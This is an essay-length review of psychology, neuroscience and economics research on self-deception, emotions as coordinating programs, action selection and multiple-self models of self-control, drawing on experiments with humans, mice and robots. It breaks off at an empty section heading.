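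Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found that people who expected to have to persuade others overestimated their test scores more. Given the chance, they also looked for feedback in ways likely to bring good news, and the confidence they gained made them more persuasive. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) followed 473 people at international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in their side's position and adjusted their beliefs about the facts to suit it. The effects were smaller than in laboratories but persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments.

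### Persuasion without self-deception

People may come to believe what they argue simply because they have been thinking of arguments for it. If so, their new belief is a by-product of preparing a case, even if it later helps them to persuade. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate this explanation from Trivers's theory. They offered some people money to write messages that would persuade others about a social issue, and others money just to summarise the arguments for one side. Summarising exposes people to the same one-sided arguments but gives them no reason to deceive anyone. If it changes their beliefs as much as persuading does, the change can't be evidence for Trivers's theory. Zhang and Rand stated their conclusion in the title of a later paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025).

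This objection applies strongly to the debaters and to the essays about Mark. It applies less to the interviews in Munich, because candidates had only one sentence to say and could not argue for it. They may still have spent the time before the interview recalling the puzzles they had solved.

Other tests have produced mixed results. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* reports that people who had deceived themselves found a task less mentally demanding than people who were lying deliberately, as von Hippel and Trivers predict. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* found that people who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire were less credible when they had to argue for opinions they didn't hold. But these participants knew they were lying, so they had no false belief to help them.

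### One belief or two

The philosopher Mele (1997) argues in *Real self-deception* that comparing self-deception to ordinary lying, with one subsystem that lies and another that believes the lie, creates a false puzzle. A mother who doesn't want to believe that her son takes drugs may look harder for innocent explanations than for guilty ones, and sincerely conclude that he doesn't. She never has to believe both that he does and that he doesn't, or intend to fool herself. In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier similarly calls the concept of self-deception misleading, because no part of a person is deliberately fooling another.

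Mele's account is enough to explain the Mark experiment. People who stopped watching early never saw the bad behaviour, so no part of their minds could have known about it. Explaining the Munich experiment doesn't require two beliefs either.

Two experiments suggest that people who deceive themselves may still hold the truth somewhere in their minds. *Self-deception Beyond Speculation* (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025) describes a 1979 experiment in which Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, including their own. Some people said that their own voice was someone else's, while their skin reacted as if they had recognised it. Critics replied that a skin response isn't a belief. In a 2014 experiment, Chinese students tried to deceive someone about items they had studied. If the other person was of high status, such as a teacher, the students remembered fewer items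 during the conversation than when they were alone afterwards. A divided mind could produce this result by putting the truth out of reach while it was dangerous and recovering it later. But facing a teacher is also stressful, and stress alone could have made them forget.

The harms of self-deception are easier to document. In experiments by Zoë Chance and colleagues, people who could see the answers to a test did well on it, then predicted high scores on a second test without answers. They did so even when an accurate prediction would have earned them money. Repeated failure reduces this self-deception, but *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* found that inflated predictions lasted longer when people could earn money and the feedback was vague.

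The social benefits also tend to wear off. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* found that students who overrated themselves also got higher ratings from their classmates. According to Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, this advantage shrank over the semester, and a meta-analysis found that people who think too highly of themselves make a better impression at first meetings than in the long run. But in a study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys, those who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over two years, though overrating their intelligence made no difference.

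### Hidden motives

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson apply Trivers's reasoning to motives. They argue that people pursue status and allies while sincerely believing that they have nobler aims, because others punish open selfishness and a sincere person is harder to accuse. The part of the mind that explains behaviour, which Kurzban calls the press secretary, has no access to the behaviour's real purpose.

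A seller who is wrong about his car acts on his mistake, but on this theory a person who doesn't know he wants status still acts on that motive. Something in him therefore has to keep track of status while he talks about doing good. This requires some separation between the processes that guide his behaviour and those that produce his explanations of it, though the separation could be slight. Someone who has been praised for giving to charity in public may keep doing it out of habit, without any part of his mind representing status as a goal.

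Simler and Hanson's main evidence is that institutions often serve their official purposes badly. For example, they think people buy medical care partly to show that they care about one another. In a large American experiment in the 1970s, families who got free care used considerably more than families who had to pay a share, yet by most measures they were no healthier on average. This is surprising if people want medicine only for their health, though patients often can't tell which treatments work and tend to do what doctors recommend. If people also have a hidden wish to show concern, we can predict more specifically that they will pay less for a sick relative's extra treatment when nobody, including the relative, will ever know who paid.

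## Emotions as coordinators of competing programs

The mind's specialised programs share one body, and some of them can't usefully run at the same time. An antelope can't sleep while it flees from a lion. Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, argue that emotions evolved to solve this problem. In their theory, an emotion is a higher-level program that recognises a type of situation, switches off the programs that would get in the way, and adjusts the others to work together. Competing mechanisms could then behave like a single agent while the emotion lasts, but the same person might have different preferences when frightened, angry or calm.

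### The coordination problem

Programs can conflict even when they don't need the same muscles. Sleep requires a slow heart and a mind that ignores small noises, while escape requires the opposite. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) point out in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* that subsystems often share limited resources such as memory and attention, so one can hinder another just by using them.

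Tooby and Cosmides expect emotions to evolve only for situations that our ancestors met repeatedly, with recognisable cues and a consistent structure. Mistakes must also have been harmful, and the programs involved must have interfered with one another when they ran independently. Digestion and reading, for example, can happen at the same time without interfering, so nothing needs to coordinate them.

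An emotion program begins with a detector that uses various cues to estimate what situation the person is in. Because some mistakes are much more harmful than others, the detector should take into account the harm from each possible mistake as well as the likelihood of each situation. Suppose a detour around a tree uses one unit of energy, and walking under a leopard does as much harm as losing 1,000 units. Even if the chance of a leopard in the tree is only 2 percent, walking under it loses 20 units on average, so the detour is much better.

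A person can be in two situations at once, such as being hungry and being near a lion. In such cases, rules determine which emotions can run together and which must give way, depending on how much each situation mattered to our ancestors and how reliable its cues are. The winning emotion program sends a signal, and each program it controls has a built-in response to it.

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, describe emotion programs as fixed routines that natural selection kept because they worked well on average in the past. They reject the idea that these programs assess a situation and decide what to do. The routines run the same way whether or not they suit the person's present needs.

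### Fear of being stalked

Tooby and Cosmides illustrate their theory with the fear of being stalked at night. Suppose a woman walking home alone hears a rustle in the bushes. She starts to notice creaks she would normally ignore. She also reacts to less evidence than usual, so she has more false alarms but is less likely to miss a real attacker. She is no longer hungry and stops thinking about tomorrow. She wonders where her child is and who could protect her. She begins to sort places into safe and dangerous, and remembers a tree she once climbed. Blood shifts from her stomach to her muscles. Her heart may speed up if she needs to run, or slow down if she needs to keep still.

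Physiologists have studied some of these changes for about a century, but the idea that one program produces all of them is still a hypothesis. It explains why they would occur together. Sharper hearing would do the woman little good if she were still hungry enough to stop and eat.

The change in her priorities doesn't make her inconsistent, because a unified maximizer would also care less about dinner after learning that someone might be following her.

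### Weighing other people's welfare

Some emotions depend on information that a person has built up over years. Tooby and Cosmides propose that the brain stores summary quantities, which they call internal regulatory variables, for things such as how good a friend someone has been or how dangerous they would be in a fight. People needn't be aware of these quantities.

Their best-developed example is an estimate of kinship. An older child who sees her mother caring for a newborn has one cue that the baby is her sibling. For a younger child, years of growing up in the same home are a cue. In a model that Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides published in 2007, both cues feed into one estimate. A high estimate makes people more generous toward a sibling and averse to sex with them. Two different motives can therefore use the same information, whereas Kurzban's account of hypocrisy depends on mechanisms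 that fail to share information.

Another variable is the welfare trade-off ratio, the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare relative to his own. In *The grammar of anger*, Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) define it by the trade-offs a person will accept. If a man's ratio toward his neighbour is 1/2, he will accept a gain that harms the neighbour only when he gains at least half of what the neighbour loses. He would accept a gain of 1 unit if the neighbour lost 2, but not a gain of 4 if the neighbour lost 9.

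A man whose ratios never changed could be a unified maximizer. His utility function would multiply other people's welfare by his ratio toward each of them and add the results to his own welfare. Describing real people may take a more complicated formula. Sell and colleagues note that someone might treat a friend as an equal over a parking space but not over a promotion.

Several emotions may work by changing how much weight a person gives to other people's welfare. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a hunter-gatherer who thinks her sister has enough to eat and later finds her starving. They suggest that guilt is the process of correcting the weight she gives to her sister's welfare. This would explain why people spend time feeling guilty when they could be doing something more obviously useful.

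### Anger as a way of bargaining

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides think that anger evolved to make other people give more weight to the angry person's welfare. A person gets angry when someone's behaviour shows that they give his welfare less weight than he feels entitled to. He then threatens to withdraw his help or do harm unless he is treated better. As Frank argued, such threats are more credible if anger would make him carry them out even at a loss to himself. This bargain is between two people rather than between one person's interests, but it requires the angry person's face, voice, memory and arguments to work together.

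The theory predicts that victims will be angrier if the harm was large, if the offender gained little from it, and if he knew who he was harming. An offender who wants to calm his victim should therefore say that the harm was small, that he gained a lot, or that he didn't know who would suffer. Sell and colleagues tested these six predictions in 23 experiments. Most participants were from the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey, and others were Shuar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

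In *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, Righi and Silva Júnior (2025) repeated two earlier experiments with 225 Brazilians. In one, people imagined that a classmate pushed in front of them at a pay phone and made them miss their bus. They then learned that his call had saved a winning lottery ticket, worth either a small sum, such as $5, or a large one, such as $1,000. In the other, people imagined that a prankster hid a slug or cockroach in their lunch on a class trip, either knowing or not knowing whose lunch it was. The table shows the difference between the average changes in anger in the two versions of each story, in standard deviations.

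| Country | More anger when the ticket was worth little | More anger when the prankster knew his victim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.15 | 2.6 |
| Australia | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| Romania | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Turkey | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Brazil | 0.55 | 1.37 |

The lottery result contradicts equity theory, which holds that people get angry about unequal outcomes. If an offender gains 5 by making someone lose 5, the gap between them grows by 10. If he gains only 2 from the same loss, it grows by 7. Equity theory therefore predicts more anger when the offender gains more.

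Among 63 Shuar adults, the results were mixed. Women imagined that a visitor had taken their cooking pot without asking. They were less angry if she had used it to brew a drink for the president of the Shuar Federation than if she had brewed it for her husband. Men imagined that someone had borrowed their chainsaw, and their anger did not differ significantly depending on whether he had cut firewood or cleared a tree that was blocking his truck home. Sell and colleagues suggest that this is because firewood is valuable to people who cook with it, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

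People in all six cultures also preferred the excuses the theory predicts. The differences were as large as eight standard deviations, but they were probably inflated because the same people rated each excuse and its opposite.

All the participants only imagined a wrong, so they may have reported what they think makes people angry. Most people would say that a good reason partly excuses a harm, whatever they think about evolution. A less obvious prediction is that people with more bargaining power get angry more easily. In *Anthropometric Correlates of Human Anger*, Price, Dunn and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Sell, Tooby and Cosmides found that stronger men, and women who considered themselves attractive, were more prone to anger.

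Price and colleagues tested this with a body scanner and found only partial support. Most of their significant results appeared only after they excluded 27 participants over 23, which left 40 men and 51 women. Among these men, the more muscular were more prone to anger but didn't report significantly more fights. The women's anger was related to how attractive they thought they were, but hardly at all to their measurements. However, *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* reports that among Aka hunter-gatherers, stronger people had a reputation for getting angrier. Such correlations fit the theory, but they could also arise if strong boys simply learn that shouting gets them what they want.

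### Rewards, reasoning and motivational systems

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, proposes that emotions have a different main function, which is to help an animal learn what to do. He defines emotions as the states that occur when an animal receives, loses or fails to receive a reward or punishment. Genes specify perhaps 100 basic rewards and punishers, and the animal learns which actions will bring or prevent them. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) lists sweet tastes, pain, smiles and a good reputation among these rewards and punishers.

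In Rolls's account, losing an expected reward produces anger if a person can do something about it and sadness if they can't. This alone doesn't explain why the value of a stranger's lottery ticket affects anger about a missed bus. Rolls could reply that the queue-jumper's disregard is itself a punishment, since his list includes reputation and unreturned favours.

Rolls also describes several routes from rewards to behaviour, which can conflict. An animal that has recently learned to work for food will stop when it is full. After long practice, it may keep responding even when full, because the behaviour has become a habit that no longer depends on the value of the food. People have a further route through reasoning, which lets them find other ways to get a reward or set different goals. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, for example, but a couple may use contraception because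 they want more time for their work, a goal that serves their own ends rather than the spread of their genes.

Researchers disagree about how many motives humans and other animals have. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who stimulated animals' brains electrically, counted seven basic emotional systems, including fear, rage, care and play. Marco Del Giudice has proposed a broader set of motivational systems, for goals such as status, mating and caring for children, which activate emotions. A parent's caregiving system might produce fear when a child runs toward a road and joy when she comes back. On this view, knowing that someone is afraid is not enough to predict what he will do, because fear may make him run from a fire to save himself or into it to save his child.

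### Emotions as constructions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that people inherit a separate program for each emotion. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and interprets bodily sensations using concepts that people learn from their culture. A racing heart might become fear before an exam and excitement before a party. In her view, prediction, memory and categorisation, none of which is specific to emotion, are enough to produce both.

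If each emotion had its own program, we might expect it to have a distinctive effect on the body. Paul Ekman and colleagues reported such patterns in 1983. But in 2018, Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues combined about 200 experiments and found that bodily responses varied too much within each emotion for any pattern to identify it reliably. This does not necessarily contradict Tooby and Cosmides, since they expect a frightened person's heart to behave differently when she runs and when she hides. But a theory that allows both responses is harder to refute. To test it, researchers would have to describe the threat closely enough to predict which response will occur.

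Evidence from facial expressions is also mixed. In Ekman's studies, people from many cultures matched the same faces to the same emotions. Sell and colleagues note that children born blind also make normal angry faces, which they can't have copied by sight. But when Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles, the piles didn't match the expected categories. Participants in earlier studies had often chosen from a short list of emotion words, which may have created some of the agreement. In any case, Tooby and Cosmides think some emotions, such as guilt and jealousy, have no facial expression.

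The anger experiments are better evidence that people everywhere share a logic of what provokes anger, though Barrett could reply that every society has to teach people to distinguish careless harm from malice. Sell and colleagues answer that outsiders tend to want harsher punishment for someone who picks victims at random, while the victims are less angry with him, so victims can't simply be following the general norm. But outsiders may want a random attacker punished because they could be next, and a culture could teach victims and bystanders to respond differently. The evidence for a shared logic is still stronger than the evidence that anger has a fixed bodily signature.

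### How preferences change with emotion

On either view, people may want different things in different emotional states. Suppose a man plans at noon to fetch a ladder from his garden shed after dark. He knows that the garden is safe and that he will feel nervous. At eleven that night he stands at the back door, sees and hears nothing unusual, and decides to do without the ladder. If he correctly predicted his nervousness, he has learned nothing since noon, yet his preference has reversed. Darkness was a good sign of danger for his ancestors, and it still triggers his fear even though he knows he is safe.

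This kind of reversal doesn't depend on how soon a reward will arrive. A program that responds to cues, such as the smell of tobacco, could therefore explain the sudden cravings that are a problem for Ainslie's discount curve.

Anger can also change how people weigh others' welfare. Suppose the man whose ratio toward his neighbour was 1/2 gets angry, and the ratio falls to 1/4. He will now take a gain of 4 units even if his neighbour loses 9, which he would have refused to do before. If he is angry because the neighbour has just shown little concern for him, the change could still fit one fixed utility function in which he values people according to how much they value him. It is much harder to reconcile with such a function if he is angry about the traffic and takes it out on his neighbour.

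People who know that their anger will pass can plan for it. An employee may make it a rule to wait until the next morning before sending angry emails. But on the night he is furious enough to resign, he may send his resignation letter at once, because he knows he won't want to when he has calmed down.

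## How competing drives are reduced to one action

An animal has only one set of legs, so it can't run to a food dish and a hiding place at the same time. An emotion program such as fear may switch off some of the animal's other goals for a while, but several conflicting goals often stay active. Spurrett (2025), in *Postcard from inside the black box*, points out that all behavioral tendencies compete for the same limited set of movements. Researchers call the process that settles this competition action selection.

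### What a selection mechanism has to do

*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González et al., 2024) lists the requirements for a mechanism that selects one action. Other things being equal, it should favour the action with the most support from the animal's needs and surroundings. It should give that action full control of the muscles and keep competing actions from interfering, since a rat that starts to flee while picking up a pellet will probably drop it. It should also settle close contests quickly so that the animal doesn't dither.

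Suppose an animal's hunger is 5.1 and its thirst is 5.0, and the food and water are at opposite ends of a field. It walks to the food, and a few bites bring its hunger down to 4.9. If it always served the stronger need, it would now walk to the water, take a few sips and walk back. Adding a bonus to the need it is already serving prevents this constant switching. With a bonus of 1, it eats until its hunger falls below 4, then drinks until its thirst falls below 3.

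The bonus makes choices depend on history. With a hunger of 4.5 and a thirst of 5, this animal keeps eating if it is at the food and keeps drinking if it is at the water. A unified maximizer that accounted for the effort of walking would behave in much the same way, so this pattern need not reflect an inconsistent preference.

### Mutual inhibition, summed votes and a central switch

In a winner-take-all design, subsystems inhibit one another until the most active one has suppressed the others. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) describes a simulated network in which two groups of neurons compete this way. When both groups got equal input, each won about half the time. Neurons fire partly at random, and their firing just before the input arrived predicted the winner on more than 68 percent of trials. An animal may therefore eat first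 one morning and drink first the next even if its needs are the same on both days.

In another design, each drive scores every available action, and the system takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a hungry, frightened rat can run to a dish in the middle of an open floor, hide in a corner, or search for crumbs along the wall.

| | Hunger | Fear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the dish | 10 | 0 | 10 |
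| Hide in the corner | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Search along the wall | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Under a winner-take-all rule, the action with the highest single score wins, so the rat runs to the dish. If the scores are added instead, the rat searches along the wall, although that is not the top-scoring action for either drive. Adding can therefore produce compromises that winner-take-all misses, but the result depends on how the drives are weighted. If hunger counts double, the dish gets 20 and the wall 19, so the rat runs to the dish.

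The votes also have to be for whole actions, such as running to the food. If a rat with food to its left and shelter to its right averaged the two directions instead, it would run straight ahead and reach neither.

Mutual inhibition takes a lot of wiring. If each of ten subsystems inhibits all the others, they need 90 connections, and an eleventh subsystem adds 20 more. If each one instead sends a signal to a central switch and gets one back, ten subsystems need 20 connections and an eleventh adds two. In 1999, Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are a switch of this kind. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (2023) applies their proposal to conflicts between feeding and defence.

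The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly, which inhibits the brain's movement centres. Strong input in favour of one action silences the output neurons blocking it, while a more diffuse signal keeps the other actions blocked. According to *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), this system has the same basic organisation in all vertebrates.

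Prescott and colleagues put a model of the basal ganglia in a small wheeled robot with a gripper. Foil-covered cylinders represented food, and lit corners represented safe places. The robot's simulated fear faded with time, while its simulated hunger grew until it carried a cylinder to a corner. Each of five behaviours, such as following a wall or picking up a cylinder, had a salience, which was a weighted sum of the drives and sensor readings plus a bonus if the behaviour was already under way. The model then selected the behaviour with the highest salience. The robot therefore combines two of the designs by adding up the support for each action and then picking a single winner.

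The robot behaved sensibly only within a range of simulated dopamine, a chemical that adjusts the circuit. With too little, it slowed down and eventually couldn't start moving, though stronger drives partly offset this. When dopamine was too high, the robot mixed parts of losing actions into the winning one and sometimes switched actions more often. These failures resemble some effects of Parkinson's disease and of drugs that act on dopamine.

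The resemblance supports the theory only modestly, because the experimenters had tuned the robot's weights by hand. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) provide a tougher test in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*. They based their model on monkey anatomy and recordings of the circuit at rest, and it still selected actions. They add that researchers still debate how the parts of the real circuit work together.

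### The argument for a common currency

A central switch compares hunger with fear only by how salient each is. In 1975, David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that an animal needs a common currency, a single scale of value for comparing drives, because all its incompatible tendencies must pass through the same final path to behaviour. They also argued that if an animal's choices are consistent, we can describe it as maximizing a single quantity.

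That description doesn't specify what the parts of the animal are doing. In the rat example, adding the scores ranks the wall first, then the dish, then the corner, while going by the highest single score ranks the dish first, then the corner, then the wall. Each ranking is consistent, so we could write a utility function that the rat maximizes under either design. But the rat has the same two opposed drives in both cases, and neither drive has the total as its goal.

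Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, distinguishes a currency that describes a pattern of choices from one that the brain uses to produce them. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they run into, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them because egg-laying releases a hormone that stops their mouths from moving. We could say that a slug values its eggs more than a meal, but nothing in the slug represents either value.

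Experiments on rats by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover provide better evidence of a currency inside the brain. The rats chose between tasty liquids and electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathways, and they valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts. To do this, the brain probably has to put the two rewards on a common scale, though the experiments don't show that fear or the urge to sleep goes on the same scale.

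Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, suggests that animals and people rank their needs by how much pleasure they get from satisfying them. But Spurrett notes that mountaineers willingly suffer a great deal, and that most neuroscientists in this field now think separate brain processes produce wanting and liking. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, question whether choice requires a common currency.

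A currency may also cover only some choices. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) describes a hypothetical creature that has detailed preferences among foods but switches between feeding and other activities without comparing their values. Its food choices could be perfectly consistent even if a fixed override, like the sea slug's, determined whether it ate or hid.

### One valuation system or two

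Researchers use brain imaging to look for a common currency in people. Much of this work concerns delayed rewards, because they disagree about whether the brain values such rewards with one system or two.

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned the brains of 14 people as they chose between a smaller payment and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. The payments ranged from $5 to $40, and each person received one of their choices, picked at random. The earlier payment was available that day, in two weeks or in a month. Several areas associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was immediate. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and more active when the choice was difficult.

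When people chose a later payment over an immediate one, the prefrontal and parietal areas were more active than the reward areas. When they took the immediate payment, the two sets of areas were about equally active. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one, and they matched these systems to the β and δ of Laibson's formula.

Ainslie recounts that McClure's group later replaced the sudden drop in that formula with a weighted sum of two exponential curves, so that the choice depends on both systems' valuations added together. Suppose one system discounts a reward by 50 percent a day, the other by 1 percent, and both have equal weight. The impatient system always prefers $50 to $100 five days later, and the patient one always prefers the $100. Their combined valuation of $100 in five days is about $49, so the person takes $50 today. If both payments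 are ten days further off, they are worth about $23 and $43, so the person plans to wait for the $100. The person's preference therefore reverses as the payments get closer, even though neither system's preference changes.

Ainslie's single hyperbolic curve also predicts such reversals, and the imaging results don't rule out a single system. People value a payment more when it is immediate, so the reward areas may have been responding only to greater value. McClure and colleagues tried to correct for this by assuming everyone discounted at a constant weekly rate. But if people discount hyperbolically, that correction probably underestimates how much more they value immediate money.

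Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, scanned the brains of about ten people, who repeatedly chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. They used each person's choices to work out a discount curve, which shows how the value of a reward falls with delay. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed that curve, falling quickly in impatient people and slowly in patient ones. Activity fell no faster than the value people showed in their choices, whereas it should have fallen faster if these areas tracked only the value of immediate rewards.

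Every choice in that experiment included an immediate payment, so it couldn't show what happens without one. In 2010, Kable and Glimcher added choices in which both payments were delayed. The same areas tracked the value of both immediate and delayed money, and did not respond specifically to immediate payments. People also didn't always reverse their preferences as a hyperbolic curve predicts, so the results posed a problem for Ainslie's account too.

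Later work mostly supports a shared value signal. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (2019) found that activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex rose with the difference in value between the chosen and rejected options, whether the choice involved delayed or risky payments. A meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024), found that the areas active when people chose the sooner reward were largely the same as those that track subjective value. It found no area that was consistently more active when people chose the later reward, which is surprising if those choices depend on a separate system that favors waiting.

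Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2013), in *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It*, note that the stronger response to immediate rewards did not appear when people chose for a stranger. This makes more sense if the response reflects how much the chooser wants the money than if it reflects immediacy itself.

However, a shared signal may not be all that influences choice. Bernd Figner and colleagues reported in 2010 that people chose immediate money more often after magnetic pulses had disrupted the left side of the prefrontal cortex. The pulses didn't change how attractive people said the payments were. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) used similar stimulation on an area further back, and its results suggest that this area helps people focus on their own future and influences value signals in the striatum. Several systems may therefore raise or lower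 the shared signal, or affect choice after the brain has computed it. Scanners also average over many neurons, so they could easily miss two opposed groups in the same place.

### Hunger, thirst and fear in mice

Researchers can record from individual neurons in mice and switch on chosen groups of them. In 2016, Michael Krashes and colleagues studied neurons in the hypothalamus that drive hunger and found that hunger could suppress thirst, fear, anxiety and interest in other mice, but often only when food was available. The strength of a drive thus seems to depend on both how great the need is and whether the animal can satisfy it.

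In a 2023 study by Ethan Richman, Liqun Luo and colleagues, mice that were both hungry and thirsty could choose freely between food and water at equal distances. The mice chose one repeatedly, then switched to the other at unpredictable moments. We would expect such runs from a mechanism that prevents dithering. Neurons in many parts of the brain reflected the current goal before the mouse acted on it, and artificially stimulating thirst could change that goal. Because the goal was reflected so widely, the competition between hunger and thirst may not be resolved by a single central switch.

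One drive can also inhibit another directly. In 2025, Jonny Kohl's laboratory in London reported that hunger made virgin female mice, normally peaceful toward pups, attack them. Hunger neurons did this by inhibiting cells in an area that controls parental behaviour, and the effect depended on the female's reproductive cycle. Hunger therefore weakens the urge to leave the pups alone before any comparison between the two drives.

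### Whether one action means one preference

A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty is still hungry while it walks to water. It can act as one body as long as one drive wins each time, even if the winner is chosen at random. It is a unified maximizer only if its choices also fit one fixed utility function, as they would if it traded hunger against thirst at a stable rate.

Sometimes a person can act in two conflicting ways at once. Rolls describes patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who had learned to respond to a picture for a reward. When the picture stopped bringing the reward, they kept responding to it while saying that they shouldn't. Speaking and reaching use different muscles, so the systems controlling them could both act.

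## Economic models of self-control with several selves

Economists who study self-control mostly ask what a conflicted person will choose, without modeling the brain. They model the person as several selves, each just a preference ordering or utility function, and work out how those selves interact. Some models have a separate self for every moment, while others come close to a single self who finds temptation unpleasant.

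### A game between successive selves

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described a person who makes the best spending plan he can today but will want a different one tomorrow, because he doesn't discount exponentially. If he doesn't foresee this, he keeps making plans and breaking them. If he does foresee it, he can precommit by removing options or arranging a penalty. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. A person who can't precommit can still choose the best plan among those he will follow.

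Later economists treated this as a game in which each period's self is a player, usually with preferences that follow David Laibson's beta-delta formula. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they don't foresee that their preferences will change, and sophisticated if they do. In one of their examples, a person has four weeks to write a report, and the effort it takes rises from 3 units in the first week to 5, 8 and then 13. β is 0.5, so future effort counts half as much as present effort.

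In one example, writing a report takes 3 units of effort in week one, 5 in week two, 8 in week three and 13 in week four, the last opportunity. To a person with present bias, future effort feels half as large. A naive person waits in week one because 5 units next week feel like 2.5, which is less than the 3 needed now. She waits again in week two, because 8 units feel like 4, and in week three, because 13 feel like 6.5, so she writes the report in week four. A sophisticated person knows that she would put it off in week three. In week two, she therefore compares 5 units now with 13 in week four, which feel like 6.5, and writes the report. In week one she foresees this and waits, because 5 units next week feel like 2.5. Someone with no present bias would write it in week one.

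Foresight helps, but no self has authority over the others. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, shows that when a person discounts hyperbolically, all her successive selves would prefer some other plan to the one she can stick to. A unified maximizer would adopt the better plan.

The game can also have several solutions. Suppose fixing a dripping tap takes 10 units of effort, each week's delay wastes 6 units' worth of water, and β is still 0.5. Waiting one week feels like 8 units, which is less than 10, but waiting two weeks feels like 11. The person will therefore fix the tap today only if she would otherwise leave it for two weeks. She might be willing to fix it only in odd-numbered weeks or only in even-numbered weeks, and her preferences don't determine which.

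### A planner and many doers

In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modeled a person as a planner and a series of doers. The planner has stable preferences and cares about the person's whole life, while each doer cares only about the present. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awarded Thaler the Nobel prize in economics, describes the model as a way to explain why people fail to carry out their best plans even when they can work them out.

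The planner can restrain a doer with willpower, which is unpleasant, or with a habitual rule such as "don't dip into savings". In a later version that Shefrin sets out, people mentally divide their money into current income, assets and future income, which they can spend by borrowing. The more an account holds, the more willpower it takes to leave the money alone. Breaking into a new account causes the same discomfort however much they take, so people tend either to leave their savings alone or to spend a lot at once. Someone wavering over credit card debt might even spend less after finding a dollar, if finding it leads her to pay off her balance. Rules can also outlast their purpose, as when retired people can't bring themselves to spend what they saved for retirement.

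For a unified maximizer who can borrow and save freely, a dollar is worth the same in any account. It isn't obvious, then, what keeps the accounts separate, but Ainslie thinks personal rules do. He also doubts that the mind has a single planner. A man who wants to stay on good terms with his colleagues has to restrain his wish for revenge on a rival, which makes that wish a doer. But if he is to get his revenge, the same wish has to restrain an urge to lash out too soon, which makes it a planner as well.

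### A long-run self that pays for restraint

In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) assume less disagreement between the selves. The long-run self enjoys present pleasures as much as the short-run selves do, but the short-run selves ignore the future. At each moment, the long-run self can change what the current short-run self wants, which lowers utility for both, and the short-run self then acts. Because the long-run self can predict what each short-run self will do, the game has the same solution as a decision problem in which a single agent maximizes long-run utility minus the utility lost to self-control.

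Fudenberg and Levine apply their model to the four-week report. If restraining the wish to wait costs as much as the work itself, writing the report in week one costs 6 units in total. Writing it in week four costs 13, with no self-control cost because she can't wait any longer. She therefore writes it at once. If self-control were more than 3⅓ times as costly as the work, she would leave the report until week four. Unlike the sophisticated player, she would never plan to write it in week two, because that is always worse than writing it in week one.

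The model also explains why people treat cash differently from money in the bank. A person at a bank has nothing tempting to buy, so she can easily decide to withdraw only enough for an evening out. If she then wins a small sum at a casino, she spends all of it, because saving it would take self-control. She therefore judges a small bet by its effect on one evening's pleasure, which makes her more cautious than her lifetime wealth would justify. Fear of theft could also explain why she carries little cash, but not why she would treat a small win received in cash differently from one received at the bank.

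### One utility function over menus

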